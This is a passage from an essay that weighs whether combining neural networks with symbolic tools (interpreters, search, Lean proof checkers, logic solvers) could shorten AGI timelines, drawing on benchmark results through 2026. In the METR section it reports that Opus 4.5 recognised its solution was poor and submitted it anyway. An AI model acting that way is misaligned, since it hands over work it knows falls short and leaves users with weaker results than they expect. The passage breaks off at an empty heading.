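GPT-3 was about 25 times larger than GPT-J, so a calculator helped far more with arithmetic than extra size did. The model also improved a little with tool calls disabled. The researchers suggest that it learned some arithmetic from the many calculator results in its training text. The model could make only one call per question, though, and could not pass one tool's output to another. More than a million documents also yielded only a few thousand useful examples for the calculator.

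OpenAI announced a code interpreter for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, at first for a small group of users. The interpreter kept its session open throughout a conversation, so later programs could build on earlier ones. OpenAI said security was its main consideration in connecting the interpreter, so it ran the model's programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access, and limited the resources each session could use. In July, OpenAI released the interpreter to paying subscribers in beta, according to Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023).

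In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini, two models it had trained to use tools while reasoning. It used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's weights according to how well the model's attempts turn out. The models learned when a tool would help as well as how to call it. For example, they could search the web for energy data, write a program to make a forecast, graph the result, and search again if something was missing. With access to Python, o4-mini answered 99.5 percent of the questions on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and o3 answered 98.4 percent. OpenAI warns against comparing these scores with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam much easier.

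| Date | Who | What was new | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | AI21 Labs | A trained router sends sums to a calculator | |
| November 2022 | Carnegie Mellon group | A model writes Python programs after a few examples | 6 months |
| February 2023 | Meta and Universitat Pompeu Fabra | A model learns when to call a tool | 3 months |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | A code interpreter in ChatGPT, for a few users | 1 month |
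| July 2023 | OpenAI | The same interpreter for paying subscribers | 4 months |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Models trained to use several tools while reasoning | 21 months |

The last column gives the time between publications or releases, which may differ from the time the work took. Some of these groups worked in parallel, and any of them may have started long before it published. Gao and colleagues cite two systems that came before the AI21 calculator: a 2020 language model with special modules for cities and dates, and a 2021 language model with a calculator.

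Even so, the dates support the second premise. Once a model could write code, a handful of examples was enough to connect it to Python, and a commercial product followed within months. Models that could choose among tools and combine them took about two years longer. That delay would matter to someone who expects general AI in five years only if other progress had stopped in the meantime, but it continued. To teach its models to use tools, OpenAI used the same general method that it was already using to improve their reasoning, and there is little sign that the work on tools slowed other progress.

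### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Software around a model can also raise its score without doing any of the reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results under two scaffolds, called harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 percent under the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

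These two scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts, but the gap is large at every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |
| Extra high | 59.3 percent | 98.4 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Medium | 38.6 percent | 98.4 percent |
| Low | 17.5 percent | 98.0 percent |
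| None | 35.2 percent | 96.7 percent |

The adapter changes how much of its earlier work the model can still read. It contains no logic engine or puzzle solver. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the problem of lost reasoning in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model wrote private reasoning about the game before each move, and the official harness deleted it after the move. The model could still read a list of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game repeatedly, with less and less information.

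OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its private reasoning from move to move and used compaction (summarising a long conversation and continuing from the summary) instead of deleting old material. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The lower score had therefore largely reflected the loss of earlier reasoning and other material, which made it a poor measure of how well networks discover abstract rules. OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester was 48 percent, so memory didn't account for all of Sol's difficulties.

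The two harnesses also let us separate the effect of a better model from that of better software around it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised news reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score by about 55 points, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. Moving Astra to the adapter at maximum effort added another 36. The split is only approximate, since a score near 100 percent has no room to rise, but the better model made at least as much difference as the better harness. Keeping a model's notes is also a simple change that any laboratory could make quickly.

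ARC Prize observed Astra using symbolic tools in a separate setup called PRO-LONG, which let the model run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for the rules of combat, for the movements of patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened. In other games it wrote search algorithms and planners. This supports the first premise better than the age of existing solvers does, because a network with an interpreter can write a missing symbolic program when it needs one. But these games have fixed rules and definite goals, which suit programs well, and ARC Prize says that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

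### Elaborate scaffolds against simple ones

Marcus credited Claude Code's success to its rule-based code without comparing the program with a simpler scaffold. METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, has made that comparison using time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours.

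METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the performance of Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with its performance in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. It also compares the performance of OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex, a coding program that shares its name with an older OpenAI model, with METR's earlier measurement of GPT-5 in Triframe. Triframe is METR's more complicated scaffold, which has several copies of the model propose and rate actions before it carries one out. Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned Claude Code and Codex for their own models, whereas METR's scaffolds were general-purpose.

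The specialised scaffolds had no clear advantage. METR recalculated the time horizons on random resamples of its data to check how far chance could explain the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the resamples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent, which favours Triframe, but not by a statistically significant margin. Quadrupling the limit on how much text Claude Code could produce hardly changed its time horizon, which suggests that the limit wasn't holding it back.

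Some of the extra structure may even have hindered the model. Claude Code's prompts encourage the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, recognised only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, takes the opposite view. It argues that much of the recent improvement in practical use came from Claude Code and Codex, not from better models, and that METR's own software is almost certainly worse. METR's results count against the second claim, at least for the two models it tested. The first could still be true, because people usually check and correct Claude Code's work as it goes, whereas in METR's tasks the model works alone. A scaffold can make a model much easier to supervise without enabling it to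 do harder work by itself. METR also acknowledges that its connection to the two commercial programs was still rough and that small changes might moderately improve their results.

The comparison suggests that once a model has a simple working loop, adding more rules around it brings little further gain on tasks of this kind. A laboratory may therefore need only modest symbolic engineering to get most of the benefit, which supports the argument for a short delay. The result also means that symbolic engineering alone is unlikely to make a weak model much more capable. The comparison doesn't show that tools are useless, because even ReAct lets the model act and read the results.

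### Why interpreters had to wait for networks

Python appeared in 1991, and interpreters for other languages are decades older. An interpreter could not have turned a neural network of the 1990s into a general problem solver, because no network could write the programs. The first premise can therefore be true for thirty years without making any difference, since the symbolic part became useful only once the neural part was good enough to use it.

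Early experiments with tools support this view. When Gao and colleagues tried their method on several OpenAI language models, the model weakest at coding did worse writing Python than reasoning in plain text, and only the stronger ones benefited. They also mention that PaLM, a large Google model, had earlier been less accurate on the same word problems when it used Python instead of plain text. Schick and colleagues found that models with fewer than about 775 million parameters gained almost nothing from most tools. In each case the tool worked, but the network couldn't use it well.

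When Gao and colleagues replaced the meaningful variable names in their examples with single letters, the share of word problems solved fell from 71.8 to 59.0 percent, below the 63.1 percent for plain text. Python runs a program the same way whether a variable is called "money_left" or "e", so the network must have become worse at connecting the words of the problem with the parts of a program.

This history is a problem for both sides of the timeline dispute. Interpreters already existed in 2015, but networks could not write programs well enough to make useful hybrids until about 2022. A forecaster in 2015 who thought that a laboratory could have a useful hybrid within a year, because interpreters were available, would have been several years too early. It would also have been a mistake to argue that useful hybrids were far off because networks cannot do exact arithmetic and need symbolic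 software, since the missing part was the networks' ability to write programs.

On balance, though, it helps the short-delay argument more. OpenAI published the first version of Codex in 2021, and the Carnegie Mellon group had connected its successor to Python by November 2022. So at most about two years passed between a network that could write useful code and a general way of running that code to solve word problems. Better networks took longer to arrive, but laboratories were already trying to build them for other reasons. A forecast based on the progress of networks already includes that wait, so adding it again for the missing symbolic components would double-count it.

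But Python was an unusually easy case, because language models could learn from the enormous amount of it that programmers have published. Gao and colleagues chose Python partly because far more models are trained on it than on specialised formal languages. Nobody has a comparable collection of examples in which people turn everyday situations into exact variables and rules. If general AI needs that skill, interpreters may again be of little use until networks learn it, and the short interval between Codex and PAL doesn't show how long that would take. Anyone who expects a long delay would have to argue that networks will learn it slowly, which is a forecast about neural networks rather than symbolic software.

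## Search and proof checkers in games and mathematics

The best-known successes of hybrid systems come from the board game Go and, later, from mathematics, even though mathematicians have published far less in the formal languages that proof checkers can read than programmers have published in Python. These successes are also the strongest evidence that the symbolic parts already exist and that laboratories can connect them to neural networks quickly.

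### How AlphaGo's search uses its networks

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, chooses its moves by building a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move leads to a new position, and each reply leads to another. Two neural networks guide the program's choice of which branch to extend next. The policy network, trained on the moves of strong players, gives each legal move in a position a probability. The value network estimates which side will win from a given position. Predicting the most promising moves greatly reduces how much of the tree the system has to search, according to Scientific American.

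At each position s, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

- Q(s,a) is the average result of the search's earlier visits to move a, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). An untried move counts as 0.
- P(s,a) is the probability that the policy network gives to a.
- N(s,a) is the number of times the search has followed a from s, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s.
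- c is a constant that the designers choose. A larger c makes the search explore more widely.

Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the network favours and the search has neglected. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits from the current position, so that √N(s) is 10. For four of the legal moves, the figures might be these:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
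| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.09 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The search follows B because it has examined B much less than A, even though A has the better average so far. Each visit to B shrinks B's bonus, so the search will return to A unless B's average rises. D's bonus would reach 0.5 only after about a quarter of a million visits to the other moves, so in practice the network has removed D from the search, although no rule forbids it.

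When the search reaches a position not yet in the tree, AlphaGo combines the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game. It then updates the average value of each move that led there. Once its time is up, it plays the move with the most visits.

Go programs had used this statistical kind of tree search since 2006, but before AlphaGo none had beaten a professional in an even game on a full-size board. Networks that predicted strong players' moves well appeared in 2014. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. So the search method was about eight years old when suitable networks appeared, and the working hybrid followed about a year later.

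### AlphaGeometry's loop

In January 2024, a team from Google DeepMind and New York University presented AlphaGeometry. Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians* reports that it solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, the leading contest for high-school students. It works in a loop:

1. A deduction engine receives the problem in a formal language and applies fixed rules of geometry until it can derive nothing new.
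2. If the statement to be proved is not among the derived facts, a language model proposes an auxiliary construction, which is a point, line or circle that the problem doesn't mention.
3. The engine adds the construction to the diagram and resumes its deductions. The loop repeats until the engine reaches the goal or time runs out.

A school exercise shows why adding the right point to a diagram matters. If a triangle has AB equal to AC, its angles at B and C are equal. One standard proof adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and their angles match. A symbolic engine can derive these steps by rule once it has D, but it could add infinitely many points and has no rule for picking the useful one. A language model can guess which point to add, and a bad guess wastes time without making the proof wrong.

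Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives a harder example from an improved version, AlphaGeometry 2. For the fourth problem of the 2024 Olympiad, the language model proposed a point E on a line BI that made AEB a right angle. This created the pairs of similar triangles the proof needed. The system solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving its formal version.

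Symbolic software also generated the language model's practice problems, so the team didn't depend on a large stock of human proofs. Six months after announcing the first version, Google DeepMind announced a second that used ten times as much of this synthetic data and had a deduction engine a hundred times faster. The system could now solve 83 percent of all Olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 53 percent.

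### AlphaProof and the Lean proof checker

AlphaProof applies the method behind AlphaGo's successors to Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) explains that a user writes a claim and its assumptions as a formal statement, then adds a proof. Compiling the file checks the proof, reports errors and lists the goals that remain. For instance, one command starts a proof by induction, which replaces a claim about every whole number with two goals, proving it for 0 and proving that if it holds for n, it holds for n + 1.

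Proving a theorem this way resembles a game in which the remaining goals are the position, the commands are the moves, and an empty list of goals is a win. AlphaZero, a reinforcement learning method, had already mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Because of the resemblance, Google DeepMind could combine AlphaZero with a language model and use Lean to determine the result of each game.

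The team lacked enough problems because people had written little mathematics in Lean. Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting collection at 80 million formal problems. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each one, and every verified proof adjusted the network so that it could solve harder problems later. Mistranslations did limited damage during training, since a wrongly translated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

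For the most difficult problems, AlphaProof continues training on the problem itself. The *Nature* paper on the system, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025), calls this test-time reinforcement learning. AlphaProof generates up to millions of variants of the problem and learns from its attempts to prove them. A variant might add an assumption or replace a general number with a small one. Proofs of the easier variants can teach the network steps it needs for the original problem.

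At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The four solutions earned full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold medal threshold.

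The systems had help that the contestants did not. People translated the problems into formal language by hand. Contestants get nine hours, whereas the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. Questions of the form "find all pairs (a, b)" needed another step, because Lean can check a proposed answer but doesn't suggest one. Google DeepMind had Gemini, with access to Python, generate hundreds of candidate answers, and it guessed correctly on every problem that required one. A reader quotes the paper on this step in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, an online discussion that Wieser (2025) opened.

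### How long the three systems took

| System | Symbolic part | Neural part | Working hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Statistical tree search, 2006 | Networks that predict expert moves, 2014 | October 2015 |
| AlphaGeometry | Rule-based geometry provers, 1959 | Transformers, the network design behind language models, 2017 | January 2024 |
| AlphaProof | Lean, 2013 | AlphaZero, 2017, and Gemini, December 2023 | July 2024 |

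The symbolic part came first in all three cases, which supports the first premise. But besides software, the symbolic part of AlphaProof relied on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have spent years writing in Lean. Google DeepMind says AlphaProof would have been impossible without the people who built Lean and Mathlib. Few other subjects have anything like Mathlib, so a laboratory that wanted to build a similar system for another subject might have to build the library first.

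The evidence for the second premise depends on which neural advance we count from. AlphaProof appeared seven months after Gemini but nearly seven years after AlphaZero, and AlphaGeometry appeared more than six years after transformers. The long intervals are upper limits on the time it took to connect the parts, since the transformers of 2017 were much weaker than those of 2024 and nobody was working on the connection for most of the period. AlphaProof's team also had a head start because AlphaZero already combined learning and search. A large, expert team can probably build a hybrid for one well-defined field in a few years or less.

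### Olympiad gold without a proof checker

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 points on that year's Olympiad problems, enough for gold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model worked in the contestants' two sessions of four and a half hours, without the internet, code or other tools. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former Olympiad medallists graded them. Google DeepMind also reached gold level that year, using Gemini in natural language, without Lean. After AlphaProof's paper came out, a participant in Wieser's discussion asked whether this meant that AlphaProof's approach was lacking, but nobody there answered him.

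Hybrids also did well in 2025. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that the start-up Harmonic produced formal proofs for five of the six problems and ByteDance for four. People had to put the questions into a form the systems could handle, and the systems still needed days. Within a year of AlphaProof's silver, networks without a checker had solved as many problems as the best formal system, in a fraction of the time.

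This result is a problem for the neurosymbolic critique, because an Olympiad proof is a long chain of exact steps, and on that view a network without symbols should fail at such chains. The Decoder reports that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold in 2025 at under 20 percent. Marcus called the result impressive, but OpenAI had not answered his questions about how the model differed from earlier ones, what each problem cost and what data the company had trained it on.

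The missing details matter because a model that uses no tools in the contest may still have learned from mechanical checks during training. The mathematician Terence Tao had pointed out that nobody could hire enough people to grade long proofs for training. OpenAI hasn't explained how it solved this, but one of its researchers said that the same reinforcement learning system helped train a model that came second in a programming contest. Computers can score programs automatically, so some of the model's skill at proofs may have come from symbolic software used in training.

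OpenAI's model also left the sixth problem unanswered. In an interview with Scientific American, two members of the team discussed this as progress against hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods confidently. A network that detects when it has no proof performs part of a proof checker's function, but one unanswered problem is little evidence that the model can do this reliably.

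### Research mathematics in 2026

Research problems are harder to check than contest problems, which have known solutions and which a few experts can grade in a day. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that leading mathematicians had solved without publishing their solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness in such specialised areas is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch Observatory's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, OpenAI considered at least five of its attempts likely to be correct. The experts also found a mistake in an attempt that OpenAI had been confident about.

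A second set of ten problems followed in June. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* reports that about thirty referees graded the work of four AI systems without knowing which system produced it. The best, ProofCouncil, solved six. The article also describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which writes its proofs in Lean, so they don't need referees to confirm them. It resolved 9 of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection and proved 44 conjectures about integer sequences, typically for a few hundred dollars each. People still had to choose suitable problems and confirm that the formal versions meant what their authors intended.

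Other teams let a network find the proof in ordinary language and used Lean afterwards to check it. Aletheia, an agent based on Gemini, solved a question that Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that later translated the paper containing this result into 8,513 lines of Lean. The system completed all seven target theorems from two research papers. Aristotle, Harmonic's commercial system, failed on both papers after tens of hours, so in early 2026 checking a finished proof could still take substantial work.

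The largest body of such work came from OpenAI. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that in September the company said an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for nearly 90 years. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 groups of related results from about 4,000 problems, and that each result took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs and warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors.

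The warning proved apt the next day, when OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version at that point. Lean automatically catches sign errors that break a proof, while a referee might need days to find one. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that mathematicians had not confirmed the most famous claims, and that the independent panel advising OpenAI on the release had not endorsed them.

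Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but not whether it is well organised. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's Lean library with Mathlib. He calculated how much shorter each proof could be if every repeated piece were written once and reused. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 percent of the possible reduction, against 73 percent in Mathlib. For proofs that call no automated tools, the figures were 55 and 86 percent. Some gap is expected, since Mathlib's contributors write for reuse and OpenAI's model was proving particular results. But rewarding a network only for correctness does little to encourage it to state a useful intermediate result once and build on it, as mathematicians do.

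### Where the bitter lesson applies

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" names search and learning as the two general methods that keep improving with more computation. One of its examples is chess, where the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. People often cite the essay against all of these hybrids, and it can seem to count against them, but Sutton is criticizing built-in human knowledge. AlphaGo therefore illustrates the lesson well, even though its search tree is symbolic.

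In 2025, Sutton told *Nature* that the lesson still applies to today's AI. His objection to manually crafted symbolic additions fits some symbolic parts better than others. The rules of Go and Lean's rules of logic define success without specifying how to achieve it. AlphaGeometry's deduction rules are closer to what he has in mind, because people wrote them for a single branch of mathematics. His objection applies most clearly to the elaborate workflows that engineers have built around language models, in which some agents plan a proof, others divide it into parts and others prove each part.

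Moalla and colleagues at Meta tested whether these workflows help. Their system, h1, lets a general-purpose language model edit a Lean file, returns any errors and remaining goals, and prompts the model to summarise what it has learned before it tries again. The model decides everything else. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 598 of 672 problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, in a single attempt each, at about $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect, which plans a proof and assigns its parts to separate agents, solved 597 with the same model in up to four attempts each, at about $1.47 per problem.

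Specialised training lost its advantage too. AlphaProof had solved 50 of 100 research problems with known solutions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model that anyone can download, matched that score in h1 with a spending limit of about 30 cents per problem. The newer model may have seen some of the published solutions during training, which makes the comparison less reliable. The 2026 Olympiad problems were too recent for their solutions to have been seen in training. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved all six in Lean, using no geometry engine and one run per problem, starting from formal versions that the company Axiom had prepared. It also settled 8 of 236 conjectures listed as open.

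These results come from h1's own designers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer problems than Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on the same budget in an older simple loop, but overtook it in h1. Moalla and colleagues attribute the difference to how efficiently the model can use Lean, including how it edits files, searches the library and reuses earlier text. Connecting a checker well therefore takes skill, but this is ordinary software engineering that other laboratories can copy.

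This is better evidence for the short-delay argument than AlphaProof is. In 2024, Google DeepMind needed a specialised training programme, a separate geometry system and days of computing to reach silver-medal standard. Two years later, a small program that connected a general model to an existing checker solved every problem. Integration had become much easier, largely because the networks had improved.

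### Whether mathematics by AI needs a verifier

Belle and Marcus class AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof as neurosymbolic, and they think this approach is likely necessary for progress. If they mean that an AI cannot find difficult proofs without a verifier, the natural-language results of 2025 are strong evidence against the claim. A weaker claim, that nobody should rely on a long AI proof until something other than the network has checked it, is more plausible. But expert referees can do this checking instead of Lean, so it does not necessarily require symbolic software.

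Software verifiers are still useful when there are too many proofs for people to check. First Proof needed about thirty referees for ten problems and four systems. OpenAI's model produced hundreds of manuscripts in one release, far more than referees could examine at that rate. Verifiers also helped train AlphaProof, because Lean could check millions of attempts, too many for humans to grade. On this view, networks can find proofs on their own, and verifiers matter mainly for training the networks and for deciding which proofs to trust.

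Stronger models have already replaced hand-designed workflows and keep getting cheaper to use, so someone more optimistic about networks might expect even these uses to disappear. In h1, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 66 of the 100 research problems with a limit of under $9 per problem, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a limit of $25. But every solution had to pass Lean's check, and the longest successful attempt across all the team's experiments took 1,123 rounds of reflection and revision. The comparison shows that better networks need less structure around the checker, but it did not test them without one. OpenAI's best models were still producing confident errors in 2026, and better networks make formal proofs cheaper to write, so laboratories have less reason to give up checking.

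The evidence so far best fits the view that verifiers are useful for training and assurance but not required for finding every proof. Whether mathematics needs verifiers matters a good deal for the neurosymbolic critique but much less for the timeline. Laboratories have already connected verifiers to their systems, so needing them would not cause a delay.

Mathematics and Go are unusually favourable cases, though, because both have exact rules for deciding whether a proof is correct or who has won. Lean could mark 80 million problems without a human judge, but no program can similarly mark an attempt to calm an angry customer or choose a sensible research question. Even in mathematics, h1 produced a formally valid disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, a proven theorem, because the person who wrote the Lean version had left out a condition. AlphaProof's training method requires an exact definition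 of success, which nobody has written for most everyday tasks.

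## Translating problems into formal language and deciding when to use a solver

Most problems are stated less exactly than those in Go and formal mathematics, so critics of the short-delay argument reply that integration is the hard part. Besides passing messages between two programs, they argue, the combined system has to turn a problem into formulas without changing its meaning and judge whether a solver would help. If these tasks are very difficult, laboratories may not be able to connect the parts as quickly as the second premise claims, and the connected system may still fail where the network failed, contrary to the third premise.

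### From a refund policy to a proof

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) and *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) use almost the same pipeline. A language model translates a problem into formulas, and a solver works out what follows from them. Suppose a shop gives refunds only to customers who have a receipt. Sam has a receipt and Lena doesn't. Is either of them due a refund?

1. The language model translates the text into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about all or some things of a kind. The arrow below means "if ... then".

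```
for all x: Refund(x) → Receipt(x)
Receipt(Sam)
not Receipt(Lena)
```

2. The solver tests whether Lena is due a refund. It assumes that she is, and the rule then implies that she has a receipt. This contradicts the third formula, so the assumption is false.
3. The solver tests Sam's case in the same way. Neither a refund nor the lack of one leads to a contradiction, so it returns "uncertain".
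4. A program or a language model puts the results into English. Lena isn't due a refund, and the policy leaves Sam's case open, since the shop may have other conditions.

Now suppose the language model reverses the arrow in the rule. This is an easy mistake, because people often say "only if" when they mean "if".

| Rule that the model wrote | Sam | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Refund(x) → Receipt(x) | Uncertain | No refund |
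| Receipt(x) → Refund(x) | Refund | Uncertain |

With the reversed rule, the solver proves that Sam is due a refund. The proof is valid, so any proof checker would accept it, but it concerns a policy the shop doesn't have. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) says more generally that a solver moves the risk of faulty reasoning into the translation rather than removing it. Pan and colleagues found a real case in which GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and so put two people in the wrong order.

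A translation can also omit facts that the original text leaves unstated because they are obvious. In one problem that Olausson and colleagues used, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. GPT-4's formulas did not include the fact that Harry is a person, so the solver could not conclude that he had gained knowledge.

Omissions are less dangerous than reversals because they usually lead to "uncertain" instead of a wrong "true" or "false". On FOLIO, a collection of logic problems written by experts, GPT-4 with a solver was right 93 percent of the time when it answered "true" or "false", compared with 81 percent when it reasoned in plain text. But it identified only 60 percent of the statements that were true or false, compared with 75 percent in plain text. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 72.5 percent with the solver and 75.3 percent without it, so the solver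 changed the kind of mistakes GPT-4 made but didn't reduce their number.

### How small errors add up

Olausson and colleagues warn that a single translation mistake can lead to a wrong conclusion, and that more premises mean more chances of a mistake. Suppose a problem contains 12 facts, the model translates each correctly with probability p, the errors are independent, and any error makes the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then p<sup>12</sup>.

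| Accuracy per fact | Chance that all 12 are right |
|---|---|
| 97 percent | 69 percent |
| 99 percent | 89 percent |
| 99.5 percent | 94 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 99 percent |

A model that translates 97 percent of facts correctly would still fail almost a third of these problems. Longer documents are even harder. A rental contract might contain 100 facts, and at that length even 99.5 percent accuracy per fact gives only a 61 percent chance of a perfect translation.

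The calculation is somewhat pessimistic. A model that misreads a word in one sentence will probably misread it in the next, so errors cluster in fewer problems. Many facts are also irrelevant to the question. On ProofWriter, a collection of short artificial problems with an average of 18.8 premises, GPT-4 with a solver reached 98.3 percent accuracy in 2023. If every error had mattered, it would have needed to translate about 99.9 percent of premises correctly.

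Under the same formula, a modest improvement in accuracy per fact prevents many failures. Reducing the error rate per fact from 3 percent to 0.5 percent cuts failures on a 12-fact problem from 31 percent to 6 percent, with no change to the solver.

### From GPT-3's CycL to the models of 2026

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe an early test of translation into CycL, the logical language of the common-sense database Cyc. They gave GPT-3 a question that began "Did you touch a blue object" and also specified the French capital and a date in September 2022. GPT-3's translation at first amazed the Cyc team because it had the right general form, with nested clauses for a blue object, a location in Paris and a date broken into day, month and year.

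When the team read GPT-3's formula more closely, they found that it represented the date as touching the object. Several relations had the wrong names or the wrong number and type of arguments, and nothing in the formula corresponded to "you". Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told *Nature*, in an article that Scientific American reprinted, that the output was "absolutely garbage" and that there is no point in just ramming a symbolic engine and a neural network together.

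Lenat and Marcus were more hopeful. They thought the garbled formula might be close enough for Cyc to repair, which could take less work than having Cyc translate the English sentence from scratch. A test of one sentence on a 2020 model doesn't show what current models can do.

Pan and colleagues measured GPT-4's translations on a larger scale. Its formulas ran without errors in 79.9 percent of FOLIO problems but in only 32.6 percent of problems from an American law school entrance exam. When the researchers returned the solver's error messages to GPT-4 and let it try again, these shares rose to 85.8 and 39.8 percent. But the answers from formulas that ran did not become more accurate. Error messages help a model write formulas that the solver can read, but those formulas may still misstate the problem.

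The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap in other tests of older models. In PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, models used correct grammar more than 96 percent of the time but captured the intended meaning only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the time. In a separate test, which used a logic for statements about the order of events, accuracy was 44.4 percent when the model worked alone and 86.11 percent when it could clear up ambiguities with the user.

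The most informative recent figures come from *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), which had AI systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. A translation passed if it compiled in Lean and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. This test agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 54 of the 59 outputs checked.

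A GPT-5.2 agent with search tools and Lean produced statements that compiled 87.2 percent of the time, but only 57.7 percent passed the full test. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of the 227 translations compiled but stated something different from the textbook. Lean's error messages contributed to this problem, because they accounted for most of the increase in statements that compiled, and nearly half of that increase consisted of statements that failed the test of meaning.

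Newer models did much better. With one attempt per statement and GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 83 percent, compared with 21 percent for GPT-5.2. The 83 percent may be too low, because a review of the two models' 54 translations that compiled but were rejected by the judge found only 4 translation errors, about 1 percent of all their attempts.

A weakness of the review is that Opus 5.5, one of the two reviewing models, assessed some of its own work. Textbook mathematics is also easy to formalise in one respect, because its terms have exact definitions and Lean's library already contains many of them.

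### What a verifier cannot check

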